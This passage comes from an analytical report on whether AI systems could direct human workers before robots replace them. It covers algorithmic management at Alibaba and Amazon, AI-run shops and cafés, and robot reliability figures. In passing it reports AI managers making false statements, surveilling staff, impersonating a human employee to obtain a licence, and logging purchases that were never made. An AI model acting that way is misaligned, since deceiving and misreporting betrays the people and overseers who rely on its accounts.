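In the cautious column, workers in simple jobs improve by one standard deviation, firms gain about as much as the Indian textile plants did, and 80% of people already do manual work. In the middle column, workers improve by two standard deviations, with simple and medium jobs averaged together, firms close half the gap to plants two standard deviations above the average, and 70% of people already do manual work. The generous column uses Davidson and Hadshar's own figures. The last row discounts only the extra workers,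 because studies of individual output mostly compare people with similar equipment.

A gain of about threefold seems the most defensible, though the middle column rests on judgement calls and could easily be off by a factor of two. A tenfold gain requires all three generous assumptions to hold at once. Replacing only the firm factor with its middle value lowers the gain from 12-fold to 6.4-fold. However, Forethought allows for AI direction that takes workers beyond the best human performance seen today, and no study of existing workers can rule that out. An AI system that redesigned the whole production process might also find savings that have not yet been found at any plant.

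### Why the gain comes only once

The gains from AI direction would eventually stop, even if they reached twelvefold. The amount of physical work people do equals the number of workers times the hours each works times what each gets done in an hour. AI direction can raise each of these towards a limit, but it can't keep doubling any of them. Once the office workers have moved to the factory floor, there is no second group to move, and new workers take nearly two decades to grow up.

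Buying more machines doesn't remove the limit as long as each machine needs a person. If the car-parts plant has one operator for every press, 100 more presses will stand idle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about past industry, and predicts that the limit will no longer apply once robots can do nearly all skilled human work.

AI direction would raise output far less than machines that make machines could. A twelvefold gain from AI direction is about 3.6 doublings, the middle estimate of a 3.4-fold gain is fewer than two, and the cautious estimate is less than one. Forethought tentatively puts the first doublings of a self-reproducing robot population at about a year each. At that pace, the population would grow about a thousandfold in ten years if materials and energy didn't run short. If the middle estimate's gain from AI direction were spread over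 the same ten years, output would grow by about 13% a year, far faster than in any rich country today, but AI direction would add nothing more after that.

Better tools raise the limit on human work. A worker with a power drill makes more holes than one with a hand drill, and AI systems could design better tools for every job in the plant. But most of that gain would come from machines doing more of the work, which is partial automation, and each new tool would still need a person to operate it.

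## How well can AI direct workers today, and what slows it?

A threefold gain assumes that AI directs workers well. So far, software directs large numbers of people in only a few kinds of work, mostly warehousing, delivery and taxi driving, and it decides a small part of what each person does, such as which item to pick or which box to use. This is usually called algorithmic management. According to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as using software to take over some or all of a manager's work of assigning, monitoring and evaluating tasks.

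Some of this software gives orders, but much of it only gives advice, which people often ignore. Good results from office work are also weak evidence of how well it will work in factories, because someone who accepts a bad suggestion on a screen can usually undo it, while an operator who fits the wrong die can wreck the press.

### One round of direction

To direct a worker, an AI system has to sense what is happening, choose the next step, instruct the worker, check the result and correct the plan. Current systems have failed at each of these tasks. If a press in the car-parts plant starts leaving a rough edge on its brackets, for example, the system has to spot the edge through a camera, work out whether the die is worn or badly seated, and tell the operator what to do. It then has to check the next bracket and move the order to another press if the edge is still rough.

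Several of the failures come from Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run real businesses. At its San Francisco shop, Andon Market, an agent named Luna inspects photos of the floor. Luna keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it, according to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Mona, the agent that runs the company's Stockholm café, is off most of the time and switches on about every 30 minutes to handle emails and tasks, according to Business Today (2026). A 30-minute interval is short enough for ordering milk, but a press that makes 100 brackets an hour could produce 50 bad ones between checks.

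Mona has also made poor choices because it lacked a correct picture of the café's kitchen. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

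Workers may also not follow clear instructions. When Luna asks the clerk to check something in the back room, he sometimes ignores the request because he does not want to leave the sales floor unattended.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test with about 25 Fortune journalists in which Andon's purchasing agent failed to check its work. The agent had to buy supplies for a conference. When it received dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. A plant system with the same fault might log a bearing as replaced while the worn one was still turning.

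The clearest failure to correct a problem involved one of Luna's workers, who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the lab reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

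Even a low error rate would produce many wrong instructions in a large plant. If 720 workers each received a new instruction every ten minutes, the system would issue about 34,600 in an eight-hour shift, and a 1% error rate would make about 350 of them wrong. Experienced operators would catch many of these, as the baristas did with the eggs. An untrained worker coached through a headset, as Shulman imagined, would catch far fewer. Today's systems rely heavily on workers who know the job better than the software does, so errors would matter most with untrained workers, where AI direction could bring the largest gains.

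### What happens when software gives the orders

Some of the best experiments took place at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, where software tells packers which items to put in which box and in what order. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that packers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages. Sometimes the packers had information the software lacked and found a better solution. In other cases they disliked the instruction or could not carry it out exactly. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

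The researchers then changed the software to fit the workers. The new version predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted their instructions in advance. In a large trial that randomly assigned orders to the old or new version, packers departed from the instructions on 24.5% of the targeted packages with the new version, compared with 30.1% with the old one, and packing time fell by 4.5%.

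The saving across the whole warehouse was probably much smaller than 4.5%. If packers depart from instructions on only 5.8% of all packages, the packages on which they depart 30.1% of the time can make up at most about 19% of the total. Saving 4.5% of the time on those packages would cut total packing time by less than 1%, assuming all packages take about equally long.

A second Alibaba experiment found a much larger effect. Bing Bai and colleagues studied warehouse workers who fetch products from the shelves, and UCLA Anderson Review reports that productivity rose by an average of 17.9% when workers believed that an algorithm had set their workload. Olin Blog (2021) describes a 15-day trial in 2019 with 50 workers, randomly split into two groups. The researchers were testing how people react to the apparent source of an order, so the gain does not show that the algorithm planned the work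 any better. Workers may suspect a human boss of playing favourites when assigning heavier workloads. The result is encouraging for AI direction because it suggests that people do not automatically resent orders from a machine, but the sample was small, and 15 days is too short to tell whether the effect would wear off.

Both experiments tested narrow software on people who already knew how to pick or pack. Neither shows whether an AI could talk a novice through a repair, which matters more for the two-stage idea.

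People override software even when following it takes almost no effort. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on stock ordering, found that store managers delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to place orders it hadn't recommended. They did this work on a screen, so physical strain can't explain why they overrode the system.

### Twelve years of staffing software at Amazon

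Amazon's warehouses offer the longest record of a company trying to turn software's advice into orders. BloombergQuint traces the effort to about 2014, when Amazon brought in the employees who planned staffing on spreadsheets and had engineers automate their methods. The first version would recommend putting half an employee at one station and half at another. By spring 2019, the software updated its recommendations every 15 minutes. That spring, executives told the managers of one large warehouse to rely on it, though the managers could still override it.

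A newer Amazon tool rechecks staffing about every three minutes. It could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to internal documents described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider. Amazon disputes the numbers, saying they come from hypothetical models. Even if they are right, 7 million hours is the work of about 3,500 full-time employees, at a company that employs well over a million people. Moving workers between stations is only one part of running a warehouse, but a saving of this size is far from a threefold gain.

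Managers have kept overriding, disabling or dodging the software. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers keep overriding its automated staffing software* (2026), drawing on the same internal material, reports their complaints that it misses what is happening on the floor and overreacts to brief slowdowns. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* adds that managers distrusted recommendations that seemed to leave their own area short of people. Better AI could make the recommendations more accurate, but managers could still have an incentive to resist them, because a recommendation that is right for the warehouse as a whole can hurt the manager who has to give up three people. Amazon concluded that recommendations alone would not change behaviour, and its plans made "hard enforcement" the goal for 2026.

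This history suggests that AI direction would spread slowly. Amazon owns the warehouses, writes the software and employs the managers, yet after 12 years it still had not persuaded those managers to follow the software on one fairly simple decision. For AI direction to reach every suitable workplace in three years, most firms would have to do far better than Amazon, with less control over the technology. Ten years seems more realistic, although managers would probably accept a system sooner if it matched their own knowledge of the floor.

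### Shops with an AI manager

Warehouse software handles one or two steps of the cycle. AI-run shops test all five, on a small scale.

The first was a kiosk in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In 2025 the AI company let one of its Claude models run it under the name Claudius, in an experiment called Project Vend. The Decoder reports that the first version lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their price. The second phase used stronger models and became profitable. Anthropic had also given Claudius more tools, including ones for setting reminders and collecting payment before placing an order, and an AI "CEO" to put pressure on it. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, though the CEO can't be given sole credit because the models and tools had changed too.

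In January 2026, Cotra remarked that AI agents could not yet manage a vending machine profitably. That held for a while at one AI-run machine, which went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock. It no longer holds at Anthropic's office, where by June 2026 Petersson doubted that people could run the machine much better than the AI did. However, a vending machine needs hardly any labour beyond restocking.

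Andon Market is closer to a real workplace. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave its AI manager, Luna, $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. By September 2026 the money was down to $60,000, and SFGate reported that sales were far below the cost of running the AI. The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also lists false statements about the shop, surveillance of employees and an attempt to hire someone in Afghanistan.

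The clerk's account of the job is more informative than the finances. Luna keeps track of deliveries and deals with suppliers, while the clerk and his colleagues do the physical work. He said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist. He also called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off. By his account, Luna has mostly automated the shop's office work. It gives the clerks errands, but they decide how to spend most of the day, so Andon Market is only a mild case of AI-directed human labour.

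It is also less autonomous than its founders sometimes suggest. In June, Petersson told Fortune that the company's agents ran businesses without any human decision-makers, yet two months later people at the lab had to prompt Luna to deal with the late employee and then approve the result. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post about its own work, Luna claims that it approved orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules with no human involved, but went straight to its human "Board" when a checkout tool broke. Luna may well make most routine decisions as it describes, but the hard ones still go to a person.

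The Stockholm café has had similar trouble. Fresh Cup's *A Company Gave an AI Agent Free Rein to Run a Cafe* puts the café's budget at about $21,000 and reports that Mona, the AI manager, invited applicants to in-person interviews that it could not attend and impersonated an Andon employee to get an alcohol licence. In the weeks after opening in mid-April, the café made more than $5,700 in sales, but less than $5,000 of the budget was left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). Opening costs presumably explain much of the spending. The café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities, so an AI manager can apparently meet ordinary workplace rules, at least with a human company behind it.

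These failures probably make AI direction look worse than it now is. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time of the dismissal, and a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows that by December the shop had moved to Claude Fable 5.2, a much stronger model. Stronger models tend to stop making mistakes like forgetting a policy or ordering eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

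Petersson thinks AI could replace the people who run a company like Walmart in perhaps two years and those in health care in perhaps five. He attributes the difference to regulation and unpredictable physical conditions, not intelligence. If he is right, $M$, the date in the earlier formula when AI can manage a workplace, would be around 2028 for large shops. His estimate is probably optimistic, because he sells software for running companies with AI agents and his own shop has yet to make a profit. More can also go wrong in a car-parts plant than in a shop.

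### Strangers hired by the hour

AI agents can also hire strangers. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents post physical jobs and pay people in cryptocurrency when they finish. It soon carried more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour, according to Semafor. One agent helping to run a convention detected that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more.

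That example worked from start to finish, but many others did not. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that drew 30 applicants and still was not done. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter earned nothing in two days on the site. Workers were plentiful. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites a mid-February figure of more than 518,000 sign-ups, or about 47 people for every job.

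The agents apparently struggled to choose an applicant, agree on the details and see the job through. An existing firm avoids much of this because it already knows its workers and pays them every month. RentAHuman is therefore a poor guide to how well AI would direct workers in the car-parts plant, though it may be a fair guide to how well an AI would do so without an existing firm. In its profile at the startup investor Y Combinator, the company now says it is trying something closer to a workplace, an AI-managed laundromat.

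### What better AI would fix

Errors in the AI's knowledge of the site should decline fastest. A stronger model with more cameras would recognise the electrical cover, and a complete list of the kitchen's equipment would have prevented the egg order. The same goes for lost policies and muddled records. Petersson admits that Andon's agents are very good at a single task but "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred at once, and a plant with 1,000 employees would routinely have that many. One remedy is to run many copies of the system, each managing a few workers, but the copies would have to follow a common plan.

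Some knowledge will take longer for AI systems to capture. An operator feels through the handle that a bolt is about to strip, or hears that a press sounds wrong. More sensors could capture part of this, but until someone buys and fits them, the system must rely on the worker to report it. Alibaba's packers who had better information than the algorithm are a simple example of the same problem.

Better AI would also shorten training, though workers would still need to practise. It could spot a mistake within seconds and explain it in the worker's own language as many times as needed, which would make each practice attempt more useful. But a person who has never welded can know exactly how fast to move the torch and still make a bad weld, because manual skill comes from repetition.

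How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose the car-parts plant moves 200 office workers to the factory floor, where they start at half the normal speed and improve steadily to full speed over six months. They would average three-quarters of normal output in that time, so the plant would lose 25 worker-years. The plant could bear that loss, which is about 3.5% of a year's work by the 720 people who already make and move parts. Skilled trades are harder because training takes longer. An American electrician typically spends about four years as an apprentice. If AI coaching cut that to two, the training would still use up a large part of a five-year gap between AI direction and capable robots.

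### What better AI would leave in place

Tools and space limit the first stage, however good the instructions are. Once a night shift is using the idle machines, the plant has to order more presses and build room for them to increase output further, and better planning shortens construction only somewhat.

Human bodies set another limit. The US Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour policy, investigated Amazon's warehouses and found that the company sets time limits for each task and restricts how long workers can be off task. It also concluded that Amazon disciplines people for moving too slowly, "creating a culture of fear". The pauses left out of Shulman's tenfold estimate also let people rest their backs and hands. A more capable AI could watch for signs of strain and slow the line, or it could hold everyone closer to the fastest pace they can bear. The outcome depends on what the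 firm tells it to maximise, so better AI does not by itself remove the problem.

Workers resist this sort of control. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how people in Amazon's fulfilment centres "trick" the systems that measure them. It calls these practices work games, an old term for the ways workers turn a rule or a quota to their own use. An AI that watched every movement would catch more of the tricks, but workers would still have reason to hold back if a faster week led to a higher target the next week. A firm could change that by sharing the gains or by promising to leave targets alone. Both cost money, and workers who know that the plant depends on their manual work are in a good position to ask for more.

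Workers do not always resist being directed by an algorithm. In the Alibaba picking experiment, they produced more when they thought an algorithm had assigned the work. Fairness seems to matter a lot, and the scope of the orders may too. A picker given a list of items can still decide how to walk, reach and lift, but a voice that comments on each movement takes away that freedom.

Responsibility for accidents also slows the adoption of AI direction. Andon Labs, rather than the AI Luna, employs everyone who works at Andon Market, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Ordinary firms would need a similar arrangement, because an AI system can't pay damages to an operator who loses a finger. Better AI would reduce the number of accidents, but it wouldn't change who pays for them. The firm's position is probably worse if workers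 must follow the AI's directions. An operator who tries a suggested way to clear a jam shares responsibility for trying it, but if the operator has to obey, the firm will find it hard to blame anyone else. Cautious firms may therefore let AI only advise workers, even where orders would produce more.

### What the law restricts

The European Union's main law on algorithmic management is the Platform Work Directive of 2024. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). These workers have the right to get information about the automated systems that manage them, to ask for a person to review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping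 new directive*, 2026).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rights into national law. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that all the others missed it. Haász (2026) lists Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania in connection with the story in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Just before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that about half of the countries without a law were debating one.

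The directive would have little effect in the car-parts plant, whose workers are ordinary employees and did not find their jobs through an app. It could matter more if app-based management keeps spreading. Simet and Bacciarelli note that this kind of management has already spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to cleaning and care work.

California's new laws reach ordinary workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed four on 30 September 2026, listed in Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026):

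- SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.
- SB 951 requires employers to add information about AI to the notices they already give before mass layoffs, if AI or automation caused the job losses.
- AB 1883 restricts AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system.
- AB 1331 generally prohibits technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

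California's SB 947 matters most for AI direction. If an employer relies primarily on an AI system's output to discipline someone, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as personnel files or a manager's evaluation. The employer must also give the employee written notice and the name of a person who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). Newsom had vetoed a previous version a year before. Unions sponsored the new version, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

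These laws are unusual in the United States. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center says employers' use of electronic monitoring and algorithmic management had "literally no rules of the road" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

None of the four laws stops an AI system from telling an operator which die to fetch, or from checking every bracket through a camera. AB 1883 might stop the plant from using the same system to judge from an operator's voice whether they are angry. The extra work from SB 947 looks modest. If the plant took 200 disciplinary decisions a year and a reviewer spent two hours on each, the reviews would take 400 hours, about a fifth of one full-time job.

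The law does matter when a worker refuses an instruction. In California, an AI system can't punish the refusal on its own, so a human manager must be willing to enforce the instruction, but at Amazon human managers were switching the software off.

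## How close is production without people, and what slows it?

A plant without people would avoid the trouble Amazon has had with warehouse managers overriding instructions they dislike, but its robots may still fail to carry out their instructions. Some factories already run for long stretches with nobody inside, because engineers have arranged every part and movement beforehand. Robots that can handle less orderly work improved very quickly in 2026, though most still fail too often to work without someone nearby.

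### Factories that run unattended

Engineers use the term "dark factory" for a plant that runs with nobody inside, since robots need no lights. A well-known one belongs to FANUC, a Japanese company whose robots build more robots. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites a company representative's figure of one new robot every 80 seconds. That is unlikely to be a year-round average, because it would mean about 394,000 robots a year, more than two-thirds of the 570,000 robot arms that Denain and Rivière estimate were built worldwide in 2025.

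FANUC's robots build other robots, change their own tools and do some of their own upkeep. When something breaks, the system schedules a stop so that a person can repair it. The robots follow fixed programs and could not cope with a part lying at an unexpected angle. The factory also depends on outside suppliers for its materials, so it cannot reproduce itself unaided.

Most automated plants keep people on site all the time. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these plants usually have one technician for every 12 to 20 robots, and that the robots often have to stop when the technicians go to lunch. If 720 robots replaced the 720 people who make and move parts in the car-parts plant, it would need 36 to 60 technicians on hand. It employs 55 mechanics now, so its maintenance department would stay about the same size.

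Robots that perceive their surroundings and decide what to do are much rarer. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed them task by task in February and found that the most advanced were those that mainly travel from place to place. Caterpillar and Komatsu, for example, had put thousands of self-driving trucks to work in mines. Among industrial robots that handle objects, the most advanced were those that pick items in warehouses. Amazon's Vulcan arm takes items out of storage and puts them away at close to human speed, and calls for a person when it can't handle one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%.

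Assembly was well behind. No robot had attempted to connect all the cables inside a computer case, and in the closest attempt at assembling IKEA furniture, a person drove all the screws. One exception is CATL, a Chinese battery maker, which uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. That is impressive because the cables sag and twist as the robot moves them, but it is a single task in a plant that CATL can arrange to suit the robot.

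### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Google DeepMind tested it with the robot maker Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany (Gasgoo, *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate*, 2026). Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of a bin and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. A second model kept track of the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

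This is the kind of work the car-parts plant does every day. Google DeepMind has not released details needed to judge how good the result is, including the number of attempts, the length of the trial and the pace of the line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). If the robots succeeded in 24 of only 25 attempts, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

It also matters whether the 96% success rate counts containers or brackets. Suppose each container takes 20 brackets. If 96% of containers came out right, the robots placed about 99.8% of the brackets correctly. If they placed 96% of brackets correctly, only about 44% of the containers would be right.

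Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said that a few weeks of extra training greatly improved the model and that its performance fell only slightly on the real line. He has a commercial interest in these claims, but the small drop is encouraging if it holds up, given Epoch AI's concern that robots' skills may not transfer to new settings.

The same model is much less reliable at some other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid, 75% for taking down a hanging cup and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The model it replaced never succeeded at the lid or dustpan tasks.

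### Language models that control robots

General-purpose language models have also started to control robots, which was harder to foresee. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests models on controlling a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested on ten new scenes per task, with different rooms and lighting. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that Astra also led the firm's companion test, which uses physical robot arms, with a score of 79 against 75 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

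Robots are improving faster than those scores suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. Language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. However, Playground sells robot evaluations, and three months is a short time on which to base a projection. Playground also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

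These results support Binder's claim that general AI brings robot control with it, and count against LeCun's view that the methods behind language models don't work for robotics. The support for Binder is only partial, because the language models had help. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that has already learned to move the robot. A general model may therefore decide what to do next while a specialised one controls balance and grip.

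Speed affects how many workers a robot can replace. In February, Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. A robot that works at a quarter of human speed for 20 hours a day does about 60% of what one person does in an eight-hour shift. At that rate, ten million robots would replace about six million workers. The earlier estimate that they could replace 30 million assumed that each robot did the work of three people.

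### Why 96% is not enough

Small error rates compound over the steps of a job, for a robot just as for a mechanic rebuilding a gearbox. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and failures are independent, the chance of finishing $n$ steps without help is $p^n$. A robot with a 96% chance of success at each step would finish a 20-step job without help only 44% of the time.

The effect on staffing depends on how long each failure takes to fix. Suppose a robot needs ten minutes for a 20-step job, and that it stops at each failed step until a person has spent six minutes putting things right. Knuhtsen and colleagues give six minutes as the average for early warehouse picking robots. The share of the time that a robot has a person helping it is then

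$$h = \frac{n(1-p)\,r}{T + n(1-p)\,r},$$

where $T$ is the ten minutes of work and $r$ the six minutes of repair.

| Success per step | 20-step jobs finished without help | Stops per 100 jobs | People kept busy by 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 44% | 80 | 32 |
| 99% | 82% | 20 | 11 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2 | 1.2 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If such robots succeeded at 96% of their steps, a car-parts plant with 720 of them would need about 233 people just to step in when they failed, compared with nine at 99.9%. Today's automated plants have roughly five to eight technicians per 100 robots, so a robot that succeeds at 99% of its steps would need more attention than the pre-programmed arms it might replace.

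Raising a robot's success rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine-tenths of its failures. Developers found such improvements very hard in the years before today's large robot models. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, companies that ran rooms full of robot arms for months to collect data reached 99% at picking up objects. Getting from there to 99.99% was almost as hard as reaching 99%, partly because each unfamiliar product lowered the success rate again.

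The table overstates how much human help is needed by robots that notice a failed step and try again. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time and recovers from nine in ten failures needs no more helpers than one that succeeds 99.9% of the time but can't recover. Some robots seem able to do this. Rivière and Denain describe one from DYNA Robotics that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, although its success rate was 99.4%.

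Staffing is also harder because robot failures tend to come together and may go undetected. A batch of slightly bent brackets could stop every robot on the line in the same hour, and a plant with only enough staff for the average number of failures would then stand still. If a robot puts a bracket in the wrong container without detecting the error, nothing stops until somebody tries to fit the bracket to a car.

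### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxi service operates without its main workers, the drivers, but still depends on people. It gives more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

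People still clean, charge and repair the cars. When a car's software can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to remote staff, who may suggest a route while the software keeps driving. Remote help need not take much labour. Suppose one ride in ten led to a question and each answer took two minutes. Half a million rides a week would then keep about ten people busy at any one time. If each taxi driver gave 80 rides a week, the same number of rides would require over 6,000 drivers.

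Unusual situations are a bigger obstacle than the cost of remote staff. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One of them tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that one still had no fix.

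Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, and a regulator may respond by restricting all of them. Human drivers make more mistakes, by Waymo's figures, but they mostly make them separately, so a regulator can suspend one driver and leave the rest on the road. Factories that share a robot model would face the same risk as these cars, because one bad update could stop production in every plant that used it.

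Factory work should in some respects be easier to automate than driving, because a plant can keep strangers out, mark every pallet and stop a machine without leaving it in traffic. But a car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a factory robot has to touch them with the right force. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be ten centimetres off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass. Waymo's success is therefore good evidence that driverless carts could move pallets around the car-parts plant, but much weaker evidence that a robot could rebuild a gearbox there.

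### Steering robots from a distance

In remote operation, a person steers a robot or vehicle from somewhere else. It falls between the two stages because a machine does the physical work and a person supplies the skill. Some firms use it only for hard cases. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, with people taking over remotely in many unusual situations.

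Remote operators who step in when a robot fails can make up for much of its unreliability. A technician in a large plant has to walk to the stopped robot, while a remote operator can look through its cameras at once. If that cut the time per failure from six minutes to one, 100 robots with a 99% success rate per step would keep only two people busy instead of 11. That is nearly as good as raising the success rate to 99.9%. However, a remote operator can't replace a robot's broken finger or free its jammed arm, so the plant would still need some people on site.

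If every robot has its own operator, the plant saves no labour. It may look empty, but as many people work for it as before, perhaps in another country where wages are lower. The shares in the first section therefore count anyone who steers a robot as a human worker. An AI system could also tell the operators what to do, and their work would then be AI-directed human labour performed through a machine.

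Remote operation probably won't stay at its current level for long, because it produces the data that robots learn from. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* notes that humanoids typically learn from recordings of people operating them remotely. Each time an operator helps a robot out of a situation it couldn't handle, the company gains an example of what to do.

Language models can take the operator's place, but *Robot-Use Agents* lists two drawbacks: long delays between commands, caused by slow reasoning and limited internet speeds, and lower reliability than established robot systems. A pause of several seconds is a serious problem when a heavy die starts to slip, though it hardly matters when a robot is sorting brackets.

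### Hands and touch

Robots with five-fingered hands still generally do worse than robots with simple grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that robots using the July 2026 version of Google DeepMind's model and two-finger grippers succeeded at 74% of general picking and placing, 79% of sorting tools into kits and 90% of precise insertions. With five-fingered hands, they tied a bin bag 44% of the time and closed a zip-lock bag 40% of the time. They succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in.

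The tasks differ, so these figures don't prove that grippers are better than hands. The light bulb tasks are a more informative comparison because they use the same hand and object. Removing a bulb mostly requires a firm grip and a turn, while putting one in also requires lining up the threads and feeling whether they have caught. The car-parts plant has the same problem with every bolt. Knuhtsen and colleagues put driving a screw onto the correct threads in their most advanced category, which in 2025 existed only in research.

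Better touch sensors might help, but robots may need them less than engineers expected. In *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who designed difficult tasks for humanoids told Scientific American that he had expected turning a key to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence got a robot to do it using only cameras, after a person had steered the robot through the task hundreds of times. This fits Binder's argument that the machines are good enough and lack only the right controller. But the demonstration is a weak test of factory work. Rivière and Denain put the company's average reliability across the roboticist's tasks at around 52%. The robot that turned the key was also about five times slower than a person and had not been shown to open a different lock.

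Language models have improved rapidly since August 2026, while robots' bodies have stayed largely the same. This also favours Binder over Lee, who blames robots' bodies as well as their AI. But nobody has yet shown a robot doing fine assembly at factory pace across many different products, so Lee could still be right about the hardest jobs.

### Training data

Large language models are trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), while the largest robot datasets contain about a million episodes, according to Stanford University. The two numbers can't be compared directly, because an episode is a full recording of one attempt at a task and contains far more information than a token. Even so, there is much less training data for robots, because someone usually has to record each episode on purpose.

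Simulation costs less than testing on real robots because a developer can run thousands of virtual robots at once and let them fail without breaking anything. Stanford University warns that simulations often miss the unpredictability of real places and tend to cover situations their designers have already thought of. This is a serious weakness when most of the remaining failures come from situations nobody anticipated.

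Robots now need less new data for each task than they used to. Google DeepMind (2026) says one of its models can adapt to a new robot body with a few hours of data, and Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of recordings for most of its difficult tasks. Training could still take a long time in a plant with many different jobs. If the car-parts plant had 200 distinct tasks and each took three weeks of extra training, one team would need more than 11 years and 12 teams would need about one. The next plant with the same presses could copy most of the result, so training would delay the first few plants much more than later ones.

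### Repair, safety and parts

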